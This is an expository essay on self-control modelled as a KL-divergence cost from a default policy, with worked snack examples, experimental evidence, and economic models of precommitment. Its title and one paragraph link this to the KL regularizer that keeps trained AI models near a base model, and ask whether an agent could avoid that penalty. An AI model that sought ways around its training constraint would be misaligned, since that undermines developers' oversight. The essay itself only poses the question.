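# Precommitment, environment design and delegation as ways around the cost of self-control, and whether AI agents could avoid a KL penalty in the same way

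## Self-control as the cost of departing from a default

Self-control is the ability to act on a goal when a habit or an immediate wish pulls the other way. The direct method is to notice the temptation and resist it. People also reach the same result indirectly by removing an option in advance (precommitment), rearranging their surroundings so that the wanted action becomes the easy one (environment design), or having someone else act for them (delegation). One family of models, from control engineering and neuroscience, represents direct resistance as a penalty that grows the further an agent's behaviour departs from what it would have done without trying. AI developers use the same measure, as a KL penalty, to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. This raises the question of whether an AI agent could avoid its penalty in the ways people avoid the effort of resisting.

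### A snack on the table

Suppose a person who wants to eat less works at a table with a bowl of crisps on it and, out of habit, eats from it four times out of five. Cognitive control is psychologists' term for overriding a habitual or automatic response like this one to follow a goal. An agent's default policy, π0, is the set of probabilities with which it would act if it made no effort to control itself. In this example, π0 is 0.8 for eating and 0.2 for leaving the bowl alone. The agent's policy, π, is the set of probabilities with which it does act.

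KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π||π0) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a)/π0(a)]

The divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its default probability. It is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, and natural logarithms give it in nats. If the person leaves the bowl alone nine times in ten instead of the default two in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats.

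The models then assume that the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − λ × KL(π||π0)

where λ is the price of one nat in units of reward. The second term is the control cost. Suppose that leaving the bowl alone is worth 2 units, eating is worth nothing, and λ is 1.

| Chance of leaving the bowl alone | Expected reward | Control cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no effort) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
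| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

Perfect restraint comes out slightly worse than not trying at all. Under the best policy, the person still gives in about a third of the time.

There is no need to search for that compromise row by row, because the problem has an exact solution:

π(a) = π0(a) × exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ π0(b) × exp(v(b)/λ)

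Here v(a) is the value of action a, and the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. The formula multiplies each action's default probability by exp(v(a)/λ), then divides so that the results sum to one. For the crisps, leaving gets 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and eating gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the probability of leaving them is 1.48/2.28 = 0.65. To derive the formula, consider moving a little probability onto an action. This gains v(a) per unit moved and adds λ × (ln[π(a)/π0(a)] + 1) to the penalty. At the best policy, the difference between the two must be equal for all actions, because otherwise shifting more probability would improve the policy. So ln[π(a)/π0(a)] equals v(a)/λ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the solution. *Decision, Inference, and Information* derives the same form for an agent with a fixed limit on its divergence instead of a penalty per nat.

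The person leaves the crisps alone 93 per cent of the time if λ is halved, but only 40 per cent of the time if it is doubled. On this account, the best choice includes some chance of a lapse for any positive λ. The total penalty for never eating the crisps is finite, at 1.61 nats, but the marginal penalty for greater reliability grows without limit as the probability of abstaining approaches one.

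### From controlled chains to the brain

The mathematics comes from control engineering. Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considers a system that moves from state to state with fixed default probabilities, and a controller that can rescale those probabilities at a cost. The cost of each step is the log of the new probability of the state that comes up divided by its default probability, and the KL divergence is the expected cost. In the crisps example, leaving the bowl costs ln(0.65/0.2), or about 1.18, and eating has a negative cost of about −0.83. The average, weighted by the new probabilities, is the 0.48 in the table. The controller cannot make a transition possible if its default probability is zero.

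This pricing makes planning much easier. Ordinarily the value of turning left in a maze depends on the best turn at the next junction, which depends on the best turn after that, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially. The equation that ties these values together, the Bellman equation, contains a "pick the maximum" at every step, and this makes it nonlinear. With the KL cost, a smooth average over the default policy replaces the maximum. If one writes z for exp(v/λ), where v is now the long-run value of a state and r its immediate reward, the whole problem becomes

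z(s) = exp(r(s)/λ) × Σ π0(s′|s) × z(s′)

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. This is a set of linear equations that a computer can solve in one pass. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, used the method to approximate shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers. It ran about five times faster than an exact solution by dynamic programming, the usual way of solving the Bellman equation, though Todorov had not yet compared it thoroughly with algorithms built specially for shortest paths.

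In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) proposed that the brain plans in this way. Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn to act from reward, and their version is linear because of the equation above. In their model, the default policy is a set of soft assumptions about what the agent will do later. The brain stores a map, called the default representation, of how closely states connect when the agent follows those assumptions. Because the map does not depend on the current goal, the agent can reuse it when the goal changes, combining it with the new rewards to get a new plan with little extra computation.

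In simulations, the model found routes with nearly the lowest total cost through a tree of choices seven levels deep, with random costs at each point, even though its default was to choose at random. It also reproduced a classic result with rats that had foraged in a maze with two rewarding end-boxes. After receiving shocks in one box, the rats avoided the path to it on their next run, without having to relearn the route. The model can do this because only the reward at one end of its map has changed.

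Their simplest illustration has two options, A and B, and a default that favours neither. Expected reward is highest when the agent always picks A, but the best compromise is to pick A with probability 0.73. A stranger to the field can check the number: if A is worth one unit more than B and λ is 1, the solution gives e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Always choosing A would net 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, less than the 0.5 from tossing a coin. (Todorov's 2009 paper has the same example with an actual coin. Heads costs one unit, tails nothing, and the best bias leaves heads with a probability of 0.27.)

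Piray and Daw explain the cost of control as a side effect of the planning shortcut, rather than as the use of some fuel. The agent gets a reusable map by assuming that its later choices will resemble the default, and the penalty measures how far the resulting approximation falls short of the exact optimum. A smaller λ would make the approximation better. But the method multiplies very small numbers by very large ones, and Piray and Daw suggest that neurons, with their limited firing rates, lack the precision to do this when λ is close to zero.

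The default can be learned. If it slowly tracks what the agent usually does, long practice shifts it toward old routines. Piray and Daw trained a simulated agent to reach a goal in one of four rooms and then moved the goal. The learned default helped when the new location was in the same room. When the goal moved to another room, the agent kept going into the old room first and did worse than an agent with no habits.

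The Stroop task is the standard laboratory case of such a conflict. Participants see the name of a colour in ink of a different colour, such as the word "green" in red, and must name the ink. They are slower and make more errors than when they read the word. In the model, a lifetime of reading has made reading the likely response under the default policy. Reliable colour-naming therefore has a high control cost, and the best compromise leaves some errors. Because the model weighs this cost against reward, paying people for correct answers should reduce errors, just as doubling the reward from 2 to 4 in the crisps example raises restraint from 65 to 93 per cent. Piray and Daw matched their simulation to data from 20 people whose Stroop errors fell when correct answers earned a bonus. This fit supports the penalty more than their reason for it because, as they point out, any learner with the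 same KL penalty would show these biases, including one that never plans.

### How good is the evidence?

There is decent evidence that people behave as though departing from a simple, habitual way of acting carried a penalty, but much less evidence that the penalty is exactly λ times a KL divergence.

Part of the support comes from simulations that reproduce known patterns. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a model with a control policy that training pulls toward a default policy. The two policies diverged most on Stroop trials that require naming the ink colour when it conflicts with the word, which are the trials on which people are slow. Given a choice of tasks, the model also avoided the version with more conflict, as people do. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds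 on Hick's finding that response times rise roughly linearly with the information needed to settle a choice, and proposes that KL divergence from a default determines the delay. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, suggest that the dopamine system itself maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. These models show that a KL cost could produce the behaviour, but they don't establish that it does.

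Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) ran the most direct test with people, in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*. They measured policy complexity, or how much a person's actions depend on the situation. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* defines this as the average KL divergence between what someone does in each situation and that person's overall frequencies of action. In the first experiment, 97 people saw one of four images at a time and pressed one of four keys. The right key gave a reward with a probability of 0.75 and each of the others with a probability of 0.25. More complex policies take longer to carry out, so some simplification makes sense when time is short, and participants did simplify when the next trial followed immediately. But across all four experiments they simplified more than the time saved could justify. In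 the last experiment, every trial lasted 1.5 seconds, so answering faster saved no time, yet the 119 participants still fell short of the best policy.

Liu and colleagues then compared three models of the cost. A model with no mental cost did badly. A linear cost, which corresponds to a fixed λ, did much better, and a quadratic cost, in which each extra bit costs more than the last, did best in all four experiments. They had not planned this modelling in advance, and for the fourth experiment they had to assume that people cared about being right even when it paid almost nothing. Still, if the result holds, a constant cost per nat understates the cost of large departures from the default. The default in these experiments is also only a person's average key-pressing in a short task, which is much less ingrained than a lifelong habit of reading.

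In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) had participants collect points by moving left or right down a branching tree of treasure chests. In three experiments with 100 people each, the researchers made the labels on the chests less reliable, let the contents change along the way, or sometimes reversed the participant's move. Each kind of randomness reduced how long people thought before their first choice. The best-fitting models accounted for this through weaker sensitivity to differences in value, which a higher λ would produce. In these models, people also planned as if the world were predictable. Linear reinforcement learning takes a similar shortcut, since it plans as though every move were fully under control and corrects for chance afterwards. Lei and colleagues did not include an explicit default policy in their models,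 so their result supports a trade-off between effort and reward but does not test the KL term.

The formula also has some awkward consequences. If two options are equally good, the factor exp(value/λ) is the same for both, so the best policy is the default and the control cost is zero. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) derives this prediction by defining effort as the KL divergence between habits and beliefs that take the context into account. Yet choosing between two equally attractive jobs can be exhausting. The paper also considers an alternative in which evidence accumulates gradually until it triggers a choice, and close calls can take a lot of effort. KL divergence also ignores how similar actions are, as *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) points out. If someone's default is always to take two sugars in coffee, the KL divergence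 would be infinite whether they sometimes took one instead or sometimes took ten. The paper proposes using the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move between actions.

*A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown* treats two quantities as rival candidates for the cost of control, to be compared on data: KL divergence from a default, and the accumulated force that a controller applies to keep a system on course. The two may be more closely related than they look. Todorov's 2009 paper shows that in a standard class of continuous systems with random noise, the KL divergence equals a constant times the square of the control force.

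The main rival accounts disagree about what the cost consists of. Kurzban and colleagues propose an opportunity-cost account, which *When do we experience effort?* describes and rejects. On this account, the feeling of effort measures what a person gives up by staying on a task when the same mental processes could be doing something else. Limited-capacity accounts, which *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* reviews, hold that effort signals the use of a scarce capacity such as attention; a related view looks for a bodily resource such as glucose. Liu's fixed-length trials are evidence against the idea that people are only saving time, but a defender of the opportunity-cost account can reply that attention has other uses within those 1.5 seconds. The accounts also don't always explain the same thing. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using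 active inference* distinguishes at least three meanings of "mental effort", including the resources that a task draws automatically and the engagement that a person chooses to give. The KL cost fits the chosen kind better. *Deciding How To Decide*, by Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, describes self-control more loosely, as a competition between a default way of deciding that uses few resources and another that uses more, and most of the rival accounts could be consistent with that description.

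AI developers use the same KL term, called a KL regularizer, to keep a trained model close to a base model. The base model's policy serves as π0, and developers train a new version to maximise reward minus λ times its KL divergence from π0. This discourages the model from earning reward through behaviour that the base model would very rarely produce. The term applies whether or not anything in the model resembles a feeling of effort.

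## Why changing the situation can be cheaper than resisting

The formula for the best policy also gives the value of being in a situation, which is the reward the agent can expect there minus the control cost of getting it. Comparing these values shows how much removing a temptation is worth. If an evening without a snack in the house has a higher value than an evening with one, the difference is the most reward the agent should give up to have the snack gone.

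Under the best policy, ln[π(a)/π0(a)] equals v(a)/λ plus a constant. The constant is −ln Z, where Z is the sum in the formula's denominator. Averaging over what the agent does and multiplying by λ turns the logarithm into the control cost, which therefore equals expected reward minus λ × ln Z. When the agent subtracts this cost from its expected reward, the reward cancels and leaves the value of the situation:

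V = λ × ln Σ π0(a) × exp(v(a)/λ)

Piray and Daw describe this operation as a "log-average-exp", which exponentiates the values, averages them using the default's probabilities as weights, and takes the logarithm of that average. The result lies between the default's average reward and the reward of the best option, and it moves from the best option toward the default's average as λ increases.

### What it is worth to have the snack gone

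This example has a stronger habit and higher stakes than the one with the crisps. Every evening there is a snack in the kitchen, and under the default policy the agent eats it nine times out of ten. Refusing is worth 5, eating is worth 0, and λ is 1. The value of the evening is ln(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9), or 2.76. Under the best policy, the agent refuses 94 per cent of the time and the KL penalty is 1.96 nats.

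If there is no snack in the house, the agent gets the full 5 and has nothing to override. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 5 − 2.76 = 2.24 per evening to remove the snack. Most of that comes from the effort of resisting, and less than 0.3 comes from the occasional lapse. So someone who nearly always resists can still have good reason to want the snack out of the house.

For any stakes v and any default probability p of refusing, the price of removal is

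−λ × ln[p + (1 − p) × exp(−v/λ)]

With p at 0.1 and λ at 1, it changes with the stakes as follows (figures are rounded):

| Worth of refusing | Chance of refusing | Control cost | Expected loss from lapses | Price of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 69% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.96 | 0.29 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 |

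As the stakes rise, the agent goes from mostly giving in and losing reward to hardly ever giving in and spending effort on restraint. The total loss from having the snack around keeps rising but never exceeds λ × ln(1/p), here 2.30, because the agent can always choose perfect restraint, which takes that much effort.

*Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans* (Raio and Glimcher, 2021) reports the same rise in people's bids. Dieters offered an average of $1.57 to have a tempting food taken away, and $2.85 when eating it would also lose them a $15 bonus, although nobody who then faced the food ate it.

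### Once at the shop or thirty times at the table

The ceiling is an instance of a more general rule. To make an action certain, the agent puts a probability of one on it, and the KL divergence becomes ln(1/π0(a)). The rule carries over to a whole chain of choices, because the log of a product is a sum of logs and the costs of the separate steps add up. The cheapest way to make an outcome certain costs

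λ × ln(1/P0)

where P0 is the probability that the default reaches the outcome by any route. (To derive this from the formula for V, give every course of events that reaches the outcome a value of zero and every other course a value of minus infinity.)

Now suppose the agent shops once a month. The default policy buys the snack half the time, and one purchase keeps the kitchen stocked for 30 evenings. Resisting at the table for a month incurs a KL penalty of about 59 nats, and the agent still lapses on one or two evenings, which loses it another 8.6, for a total of about 67. Leaving the shop without the snack incurs a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, once. Since that single choice avoids a loss of about 67, the best policy is practically certain not to buy.

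Acting early does not by itself lower the cost. If there were only one evening and the default were to buy the snack nine times in ten, refusing with certainty would cost 2.30 in the shop, the same as at the table. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) prove in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* that an agent with this kind of cost who discounts the future would rather make a given choice late than early, because later costs matter less.

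Refusing the snack in the shop carries a smaller total penalty than resisting it every evening, partly because the habit is weaker in the shop and partly because one refusal there replaces thirty later ones. If it replaced only one, refusing with certainty in the shop would reduce the penalty only if the default probability of leaving without the snack were above about 10.6 per cent. For thirty evenings, a probability of one in 10²⁹ would be enough.

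The control cost still applies here. If the snack were always in the kitchen, the default's chance of a snack-free month would be 0.1^30, and the control cost of making such a month certain would be 69 nats. When the shopping trip is included, the default's chance is slightly above one half, so the control cost is much lower. The default already included an easy route to the goal, and the agent only had to make sure of taking it.

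Todorov illustrates the value of having several routes with a small network of paths in which two points are equally far from the goal. At the first point, every available step lies on a shortest path, so the agent can follow its default behaviour with no KL penalty. At the second, only some of the steps do, and restricting itself to those incurs a penalty of 0.6 nats, so the first point is the better place to be.

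All this is exact only if each action has a known result. A housemate who brings snacks home unpredictably adds randomness that the agent cannot remove, however large a penalty it accepts, so it may be unable to guarantee a month without snacks. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) shows that a controller with direct power over the next state's probabilities, like Todorov's, has to be noncausal, meaning that its actions depend on things that have not happened yet.

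Piray and Daw give an example of the mistake that results from treating chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them. One room in their task pays +10 or −10 with equal probability, whatever the agent does there. The room's average payoff is zero, but if λ is 1, the formula values it at about 9.3, as though the agent could steer towards the +10. The agent in their model therefore enters that room and passes up a better one. The remedy is to take an ordinary average over chance outcomes and use the log-average-exp only for the agent's own choices. Piray and Daw knew of no test of whether people make the same mistake.

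### When the price is wrong

The figure of 2.24 assumes that the default renormalizes once the snack is gone, meaning that the snack's probability goes to the remaining actions in proportion to their old probabilities. With one snack and one alternative, refusing is the only action left, so it must get all of the probability.

Throwing out the crisps helps less if there is also chocolate. Suppose the default probabilities are 0.6 for crisps, 0.3 for chocolate and 0.1 for neither. Throwing out the crisps raises the chance of neither to 0.25, but increases the value of the evening by only 0.88, to 3.63. If the person always eats the chocolate when there are no crisps, throwing out the crisps gains nothing.

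Fudenberg and Strzalecki make the corresponding assumption about choices, that the relative odds of picking two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. They acknowledge that this is restrictive. Under this assumption, an agent that incurs a KL penalty for departing from a uniform default prefers to remove any option that is worse than average. Similarly, for a non-uniform default, the formula for V implies that an option is worth removing if the agent's best policy picks it less often than the default does.

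They also describe an agent whose cost has no correction for the size of the menu, and who therefore welcomes every extra option. The two agents behave identically when given any one final menu, and differ only when they choose between menus. So the Stroop task and similar experiments, in which the options are fixed, cannot show whether people would pay to have an option removed, even if the KL cost fits their errors well.

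The agent also has to foresee what the evenings will be like. An agent that expects, while in the shop, to refuse the snack every evening without effort values both kinds of month at 150, sees no reason to depart from the default, and buys the snack half the time. But partial foresight is enough, because an agent that expects its lapses but not its effort still counts a loss of 8.6 over the month, far more than the 0.69 penalty for departing from the default.

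The dieters in Raio and Glimcher's first experiment bid an average of $1.47 before the food came into the room and $1.58 after, so they seem to have had good foresight, at least over half an hour. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) gives an example in which foresight fails. A runner promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. She may have misjudged how much running will hurt, and so walk anyway and lose the money. Or she may have forgotten how bad the pain is, and the promise holds her to a run that isn't worth it.

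If people foresaw these costs well and could remove temptations cheaply, paying for restrictions should be common. Laibson (2015) regards this prediction as problematic because so little demand for commitment is visible in the economy. This is a reason not to treat the 67 as a forecast of what anyone would pay.

The third assumption is that the change lasts. If the agent passes the shop every evening and each purchase lasts one night, refusing with certainty incurs a penalty of 0.69 on each of thirty evenings, or about 21 for the month. This is still well below 67, but only because the habit is weaker in the shop than in the kitchen.

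The default can also change. In Piray and Daw's simulations of habit, it moves one per cent of the way toward the agent's behaviour each time. At that rate, a month of refusing at the table would raise the default chance of refusing from 0.1 to about 0.33 and reduce the nightly KL penalty for refusing with certainty to about 1.1. Multiplying the first evening's penalty by thirty therefore overstates the month's total for direct resistance. If the default learns only from choices that the agent actually faces, keeping the house empty leaves the old habit unchanged when the snack comes back.

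### One set of values or two

The calculation also assumes that the agent's values stay the same, so that it values refusing at 5 both in the shop and later in the kitchen. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) describes a case in which they change. In the morning Schelling wants not to watch the late film, but he knows that at night he will want to watch it, so he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected. In his account, people act as if two selves took turns in command, with no third self to weigh one against the other.

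The two accounts predict different behavior at night. An agent with a KL cost would be glad to find the snack gone at nine in the evening, and would pay to have it removed even then. In Schelling's account, the person's evening self would go looking for the snack.

The two explanations also differ in how much removing the snack can be worth. If the evening self always eats the snack, the morning self loses the whole value of refusing, so removal is worth as much as refusing, whether that is 5 or 100. Under the KL cost, removal is never worth more than 2.30, because the agent would resist when the stakes are high. Most real temptations probably involve both mechanisms.

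### What each method changes

The model separately specifies the available actions, the default probabilities, the results of each action and the agent who incurs the control cost, so we can use it to tell the three indirect methods apart.

Precommitment removes options that a person would otherwise have later. Laibson defines commitment narrowly, as a restriction of the choice set that brings no other benefit, such as a tax advantage. Bryan and colleagues include anything that makes an option more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive", provided that its purpose is to help people keep to their own plans. On their view, a fine and a lock differ only in how expensive they make an option.

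In the KL model, fining the agent for eating the snack is very different from removing the snack. With a fine of 5, the agent refuses 99.96 per cent of the time, but the value of the evening falls slightly, from 2.76 to 2.70, because the habit is as strong as before and the agent has to put more effort into overriding it. No fine, however large, brings the value close to the 5 that the agent gets when the snack is gone. A fine can help in Schelling's case, where the evening self needs a reason to refuse, or if the thought of the fine changes the default. It doesn't help an agent that already has the right values and only finds it hard to act on them.

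Environment design leaves the options in place but can change their default probabilities. If moving the snack to a high shelf lowers the default chance of eating it from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of the evening rises by 1.56, over two thirds of the gain from removing the snack. Environment design can also change the result of an action. If the bowl holds carrots instead, and eating them is worth 4, the person still reaches for the bowl most evenings, but the evening is now worth 4.16 because the old habit has an acceptable result.

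There is some evidence that the brain treats a changed environment differently from a changed habit. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In recordings that Piray and Daw discuss, walls that forced rats to run back and forth in a hairpin pattern altered the cells' firing, but training the rats to run the same pattern in an open space did not. In their model, adding a wall changes the stored map of which places connect, whereas an animal can learn a new route through the same space without changing that map.

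Delegation changes who acts. If a housemate takes over the shopping, the first person's only control cost is that of asking. If that person would by default ask one time in four, making sure they ask has a control cost of ln 4, or 1.39. This is more than the control cost of leaving the shop without the snack once, but one request may cover a year of shopping trips. The housemate may also have habits to override, but the first person's total doesn't include that effort.

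Many everyday arrangements are harder to classify. Schelling, in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, lists letting someone else hold your car keys, throwing the keys into the darkness, keeping no liquor in the house and ordering lunch in advance. Throwing the keys away is clearly precommitment, and so is ordering lunch early if the kitchen won't change the order. Keeping no liquor in the house removes the option of drinking there once the shops close. Before then, it is environment design, because the person can still drink but has to walk to a shop first.

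Schelling, in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, also mentions people who are always late and set their watches a few minutes fast. This is a form of environment design, because if it works, it does so by changing what they do by default when they glance at the time, without removing any option or delegating any decision. It does require them to forget that they set the watch fast.

Locking snacks in a cupboard and giving a friend the key could be precommitment, environment design or delegation, depending on how the friend handles requests for the key. If the friend will refuse every request until Monday, the snacks are unavailable until then, and this is precommitment with the enforcement delegated. If the friend hands over the key whenever asked, the snacks are still available, but getting them takes an embarrassing phone call that the person would seldom make by default, so this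 is environment design. If the friend decides each time whether the occasion is a birthday or a relapse, the person has delegated the choice itself.

Schelling asks what such a friend owes to someone who makes them promise in the morning to refuse, then releases them from the promise at night. Until the friend decides, the owner of the cupboard can't be sure which method is in use.

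## Precommitment: removing one's own options

People who plan to save, diet or stop smoking can usually abandon the plan when the time comes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described two strategies for someone who foresees this. They can precommit, by making the unwanted action impossible or arranging a penalty for it. Or they can leave every option open and choose the best plan among those they expect to keep, which he called consistent planning. A dieter who knows they will eat dessert at tonight's party can precommit by staying at home, or plan consistently by eating less at lunch and going to the party.

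### What counts as precommitment

Schelling distinguishes his conflict over the late film from an ordinary change of mood. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer tries to anticipate their winter tastes and lets them decide, whereas someone who asks for a hotel room without a television wants to overrule their evening tastes. Shefrin (2025) describes a similar reversal in which people plan what risks they will accept tomorrow, then change their minds as events unfold.

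An agent with a KL cost has no such conflict and gets rid of the snack only to save effort. A definition of precommitment therefore can't specify the motive. Precommitment means removing or penalizing one's own later options before the temptation arrives.

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view that precommitment is a decision made calmly to prevent later decisions driven by emotion or craving, and distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. The usual example of strategic precommitment is an army that burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy will believe it can't retreat. A smoker who throws away a packet of cigarettes is precommitting nonstrategically, because the smoker isn't trying to influence anyone else.

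A resolution is weaker than a precommitment device. Precommitment devices, as Andreou describes them in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, change the choice a person will face or their incentives, and a resolution changes neither. Schelling (1980) tells a story from his boyhood that includes both. To toughen himself like an Antarctic explorer, he went to bed with one blanket too few. He woke in the night, too cold to get out of bed and fetch it, and resolved to put it back the next evening. But the next evening he was warm, and he left it off again. Leaving the blanket off worked as a precommitment because the cold kept him in bed, whereas nothing made him keep his resolution.

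Schelling also describes a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in the waste disposal and three hours later goes looking for an open shop. Destroying the cigarettes removed the option of smoking only until he could buy more.

Commitment contracts also differ from ordinary incentives. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) defines a commitment contract as one that restricts a person's choices or imposes penalties and has no financial upside. This excludes a bonus for every gym visit, which anyone would accept, and a membership with a high fixed fee and cheap visits, which a person with no self-control problem might buy if they expected to go often. Only people who want to influence their own later behaviour should sign a contract that meets this definition, so economists have often treated signing as proof of a self-control problem.

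### Two reasons to bind oneself

Strotz traced broken plans to the way people discount the future. If the weight they give to a future pleasure falls by the same proportion with each year of delay, they will keep their plans, because they weigh 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 as they do in 1957. If they give the present extra weight, they will plan in 1956 to start saving in 1957, then put it off when 1957 arrives.

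The usual formula for this, present bias, values a course of action at

u(now) + β × [sum of u at all later times]

where u is the benefit or cost at each moment and β is a number between 0 and 1. (Over short periods, ordinary discounting is small enough to leave out.) Today, tomorrow and the day after both have a weight of β, so they count equally. Tomorrow, the first of them will have a weight of 1 and the other will still have a weight of β.

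Under present bias, people bind themselves only if they expect to give in. Suppose that eating the snack gives 7 units of pleasure at once and does 12 units of harm later, so that refusing is worth 5, and that β is 0.55. In the shop, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so the person would rather not eat. In the kitchen, the pleasure counts in full and the harm counts for only 0.55 × 12 = 6.6, so the person eats. Someone who foresees this in the shop should be willing to give up as much as 5 units of later benefit to have the snack gone. If β were 0.6, the harm would count for 7.2, so the person would refuse the snack without any struggle and wouldn't give up anything to remove it.

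In 2001, the economists Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a model in which temptation is costly even to people who resist it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, gives their formula for the value of having to choose from a menu A:

V(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)]

Each maximum is over the options on the menu, u measures how good an option is when there is no temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. The cost of self-control is the gap in v between the most tempting option and the one the person chooses. Let u be 5 for refusing and 0 for eating, and let v be 0 for refusing and 2.3 for eating. The evening is worth 5 without the snack. The person would still refuse the snack if it were there, but the evening would be worth only 2.7. Removing the snack is therefore worth 2.3 to them, even though they would certainly not eat it. If v for eating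 were more than 5, they would eat the snack, and removing it would be worth 5. The value of removing the snack is therefore the smaller of the value of refusing and the strength of the temptation.

This is much closer to the KL model than present bias is. The table shows how much an agent of each type would give up to remove the snack as refusing becomes more valuable. The present-biased agent has a β of 0.55 and gets 7 units of pleasure from eating, the Gul–Pesendorfer agent feels a temptation of 2.30, and the KL agent has a λ of 1 and by default refuses one time in ten.

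| Worth of refusing | Present bias | Gul–Pesendorfer | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

As the value of refusing rises, the present-biased agent's price rises in step until the agent would refuse unaided, then drops to zero. The other two prices level off at the same ceiling. With two options, Gul and Pesendorfer's price is a limiting case of the KL price. Let s be the value of refusing, p the default probability of refusing, and t = λ × ln(1/p). The KL price is then −λ × ln[exp(−t/λ) + (1 − exp(−t/λ)) × exp(−s/λ)]. As λ shrinks towards zero with t held fixed, this approaches the smaller of s and t, which is Gul and Pesendorfer's price. Their agent is like a KL agent with a very low cost per nat and an extremely strong habit of not refusing.

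Another difference is that the KL agent always has some chance of a lapse, whereas the Gul–Pesendorfer agent always does what it expects to do. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model only the most tempting option matters, so throwing out the crisps achieves nothing if there is equally tempting chocolate in the cupboard. They also treat temptation as a kind of attraction, whereas in the KL model it comes from habit. Their v can easily describe someone who longs for a cigarette brand they have never tried, but π0 would give that brand a very low probability and hence almost no pull.

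Toussaert notes that present bias is an extreme case of Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in which resisting is so costly that nobody ever does it. The two kinds of agent respond differently to penalties. With a fine of 1, payable later, the present-biased agent would count the later cost of eating as 0.55 × 13 = 7.15, and so would refuse, gain the full 5 and never pay the fine. The fine changes nothing for a Gul–Pesendorfer agent who already refuses, because the snack is as tempting as before. Toussaert concludes that taxes on tempting goods do little for people who already resist them, but that restricting where those goods are available may help. A smoking ban, for example, could make life easier for people who have already quit.

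### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

If self-control has a cost, some people should pay to avoid a temptation even though they expect to resist it. Toussaert looked for such people among 120 participants in a laboratory at New York University. Each wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The participants then spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five unpredictable moments they had to type the latest number, and each correct answer earned $2. They could read the winning story during this task, but anyone who did lost the payment for one of the five answers.

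Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, having to read it, and being free to decide during the task. A present-biased person who expects to give in would put no access first and rank the other two equally, since both end with reading the story. A person who expects to resist with effort would put no access first, the free choice second and having to read last. Of the 120 participants, 43 (36 per cent) gave this ranking. When Toussaert counted only preferences for which people would give up at least a cent or a minute of their time, 28 (23 per cent) still did. Only three people gave the ranking that present bias predicts. If everyone had ranked at random, about nine people would have given each ranking.

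Toussaert assigned the arrangements by lottery, so many people got the free choice against their wishes. Of the 43 who had wanted the story out of reach but expected to resist it, 27 got the free choice, and one of them read the story. Of the other 60 people with a free choice, 15 read it.

The same ranking could also come from people who aren't sure whether they will give in and want protection against an occasional lapse. But when Toussaert offered $2 for correctly predicting what someone with the same ranking would do, only one of the 43 predicted that the person would read the story. Those curious about the story would pay more to have it removed, 20 cents on average against 7 for the rest, but those who doubted their own restraint would not pay more than others.

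This is good evidence that such people exist, although the sums were small. The 43 would pay an average of 14 cents, and 18 of them would pay nothing. Almost as many participants, 41, preferred to keep their options open and ranked the free choice first. Reading the story also clearly reduced earnings, which may have made commitment more attractive than it would be with a temptation whose harm is less obvious. Of the people without access to the story, 52 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those with a free choice. This suggests that the effort of keeping one's mind off the story used up attention, but the difference was only marginally significant once Toussaert adjusted for people's rankings, which had affected their chances of getting each arrangement.

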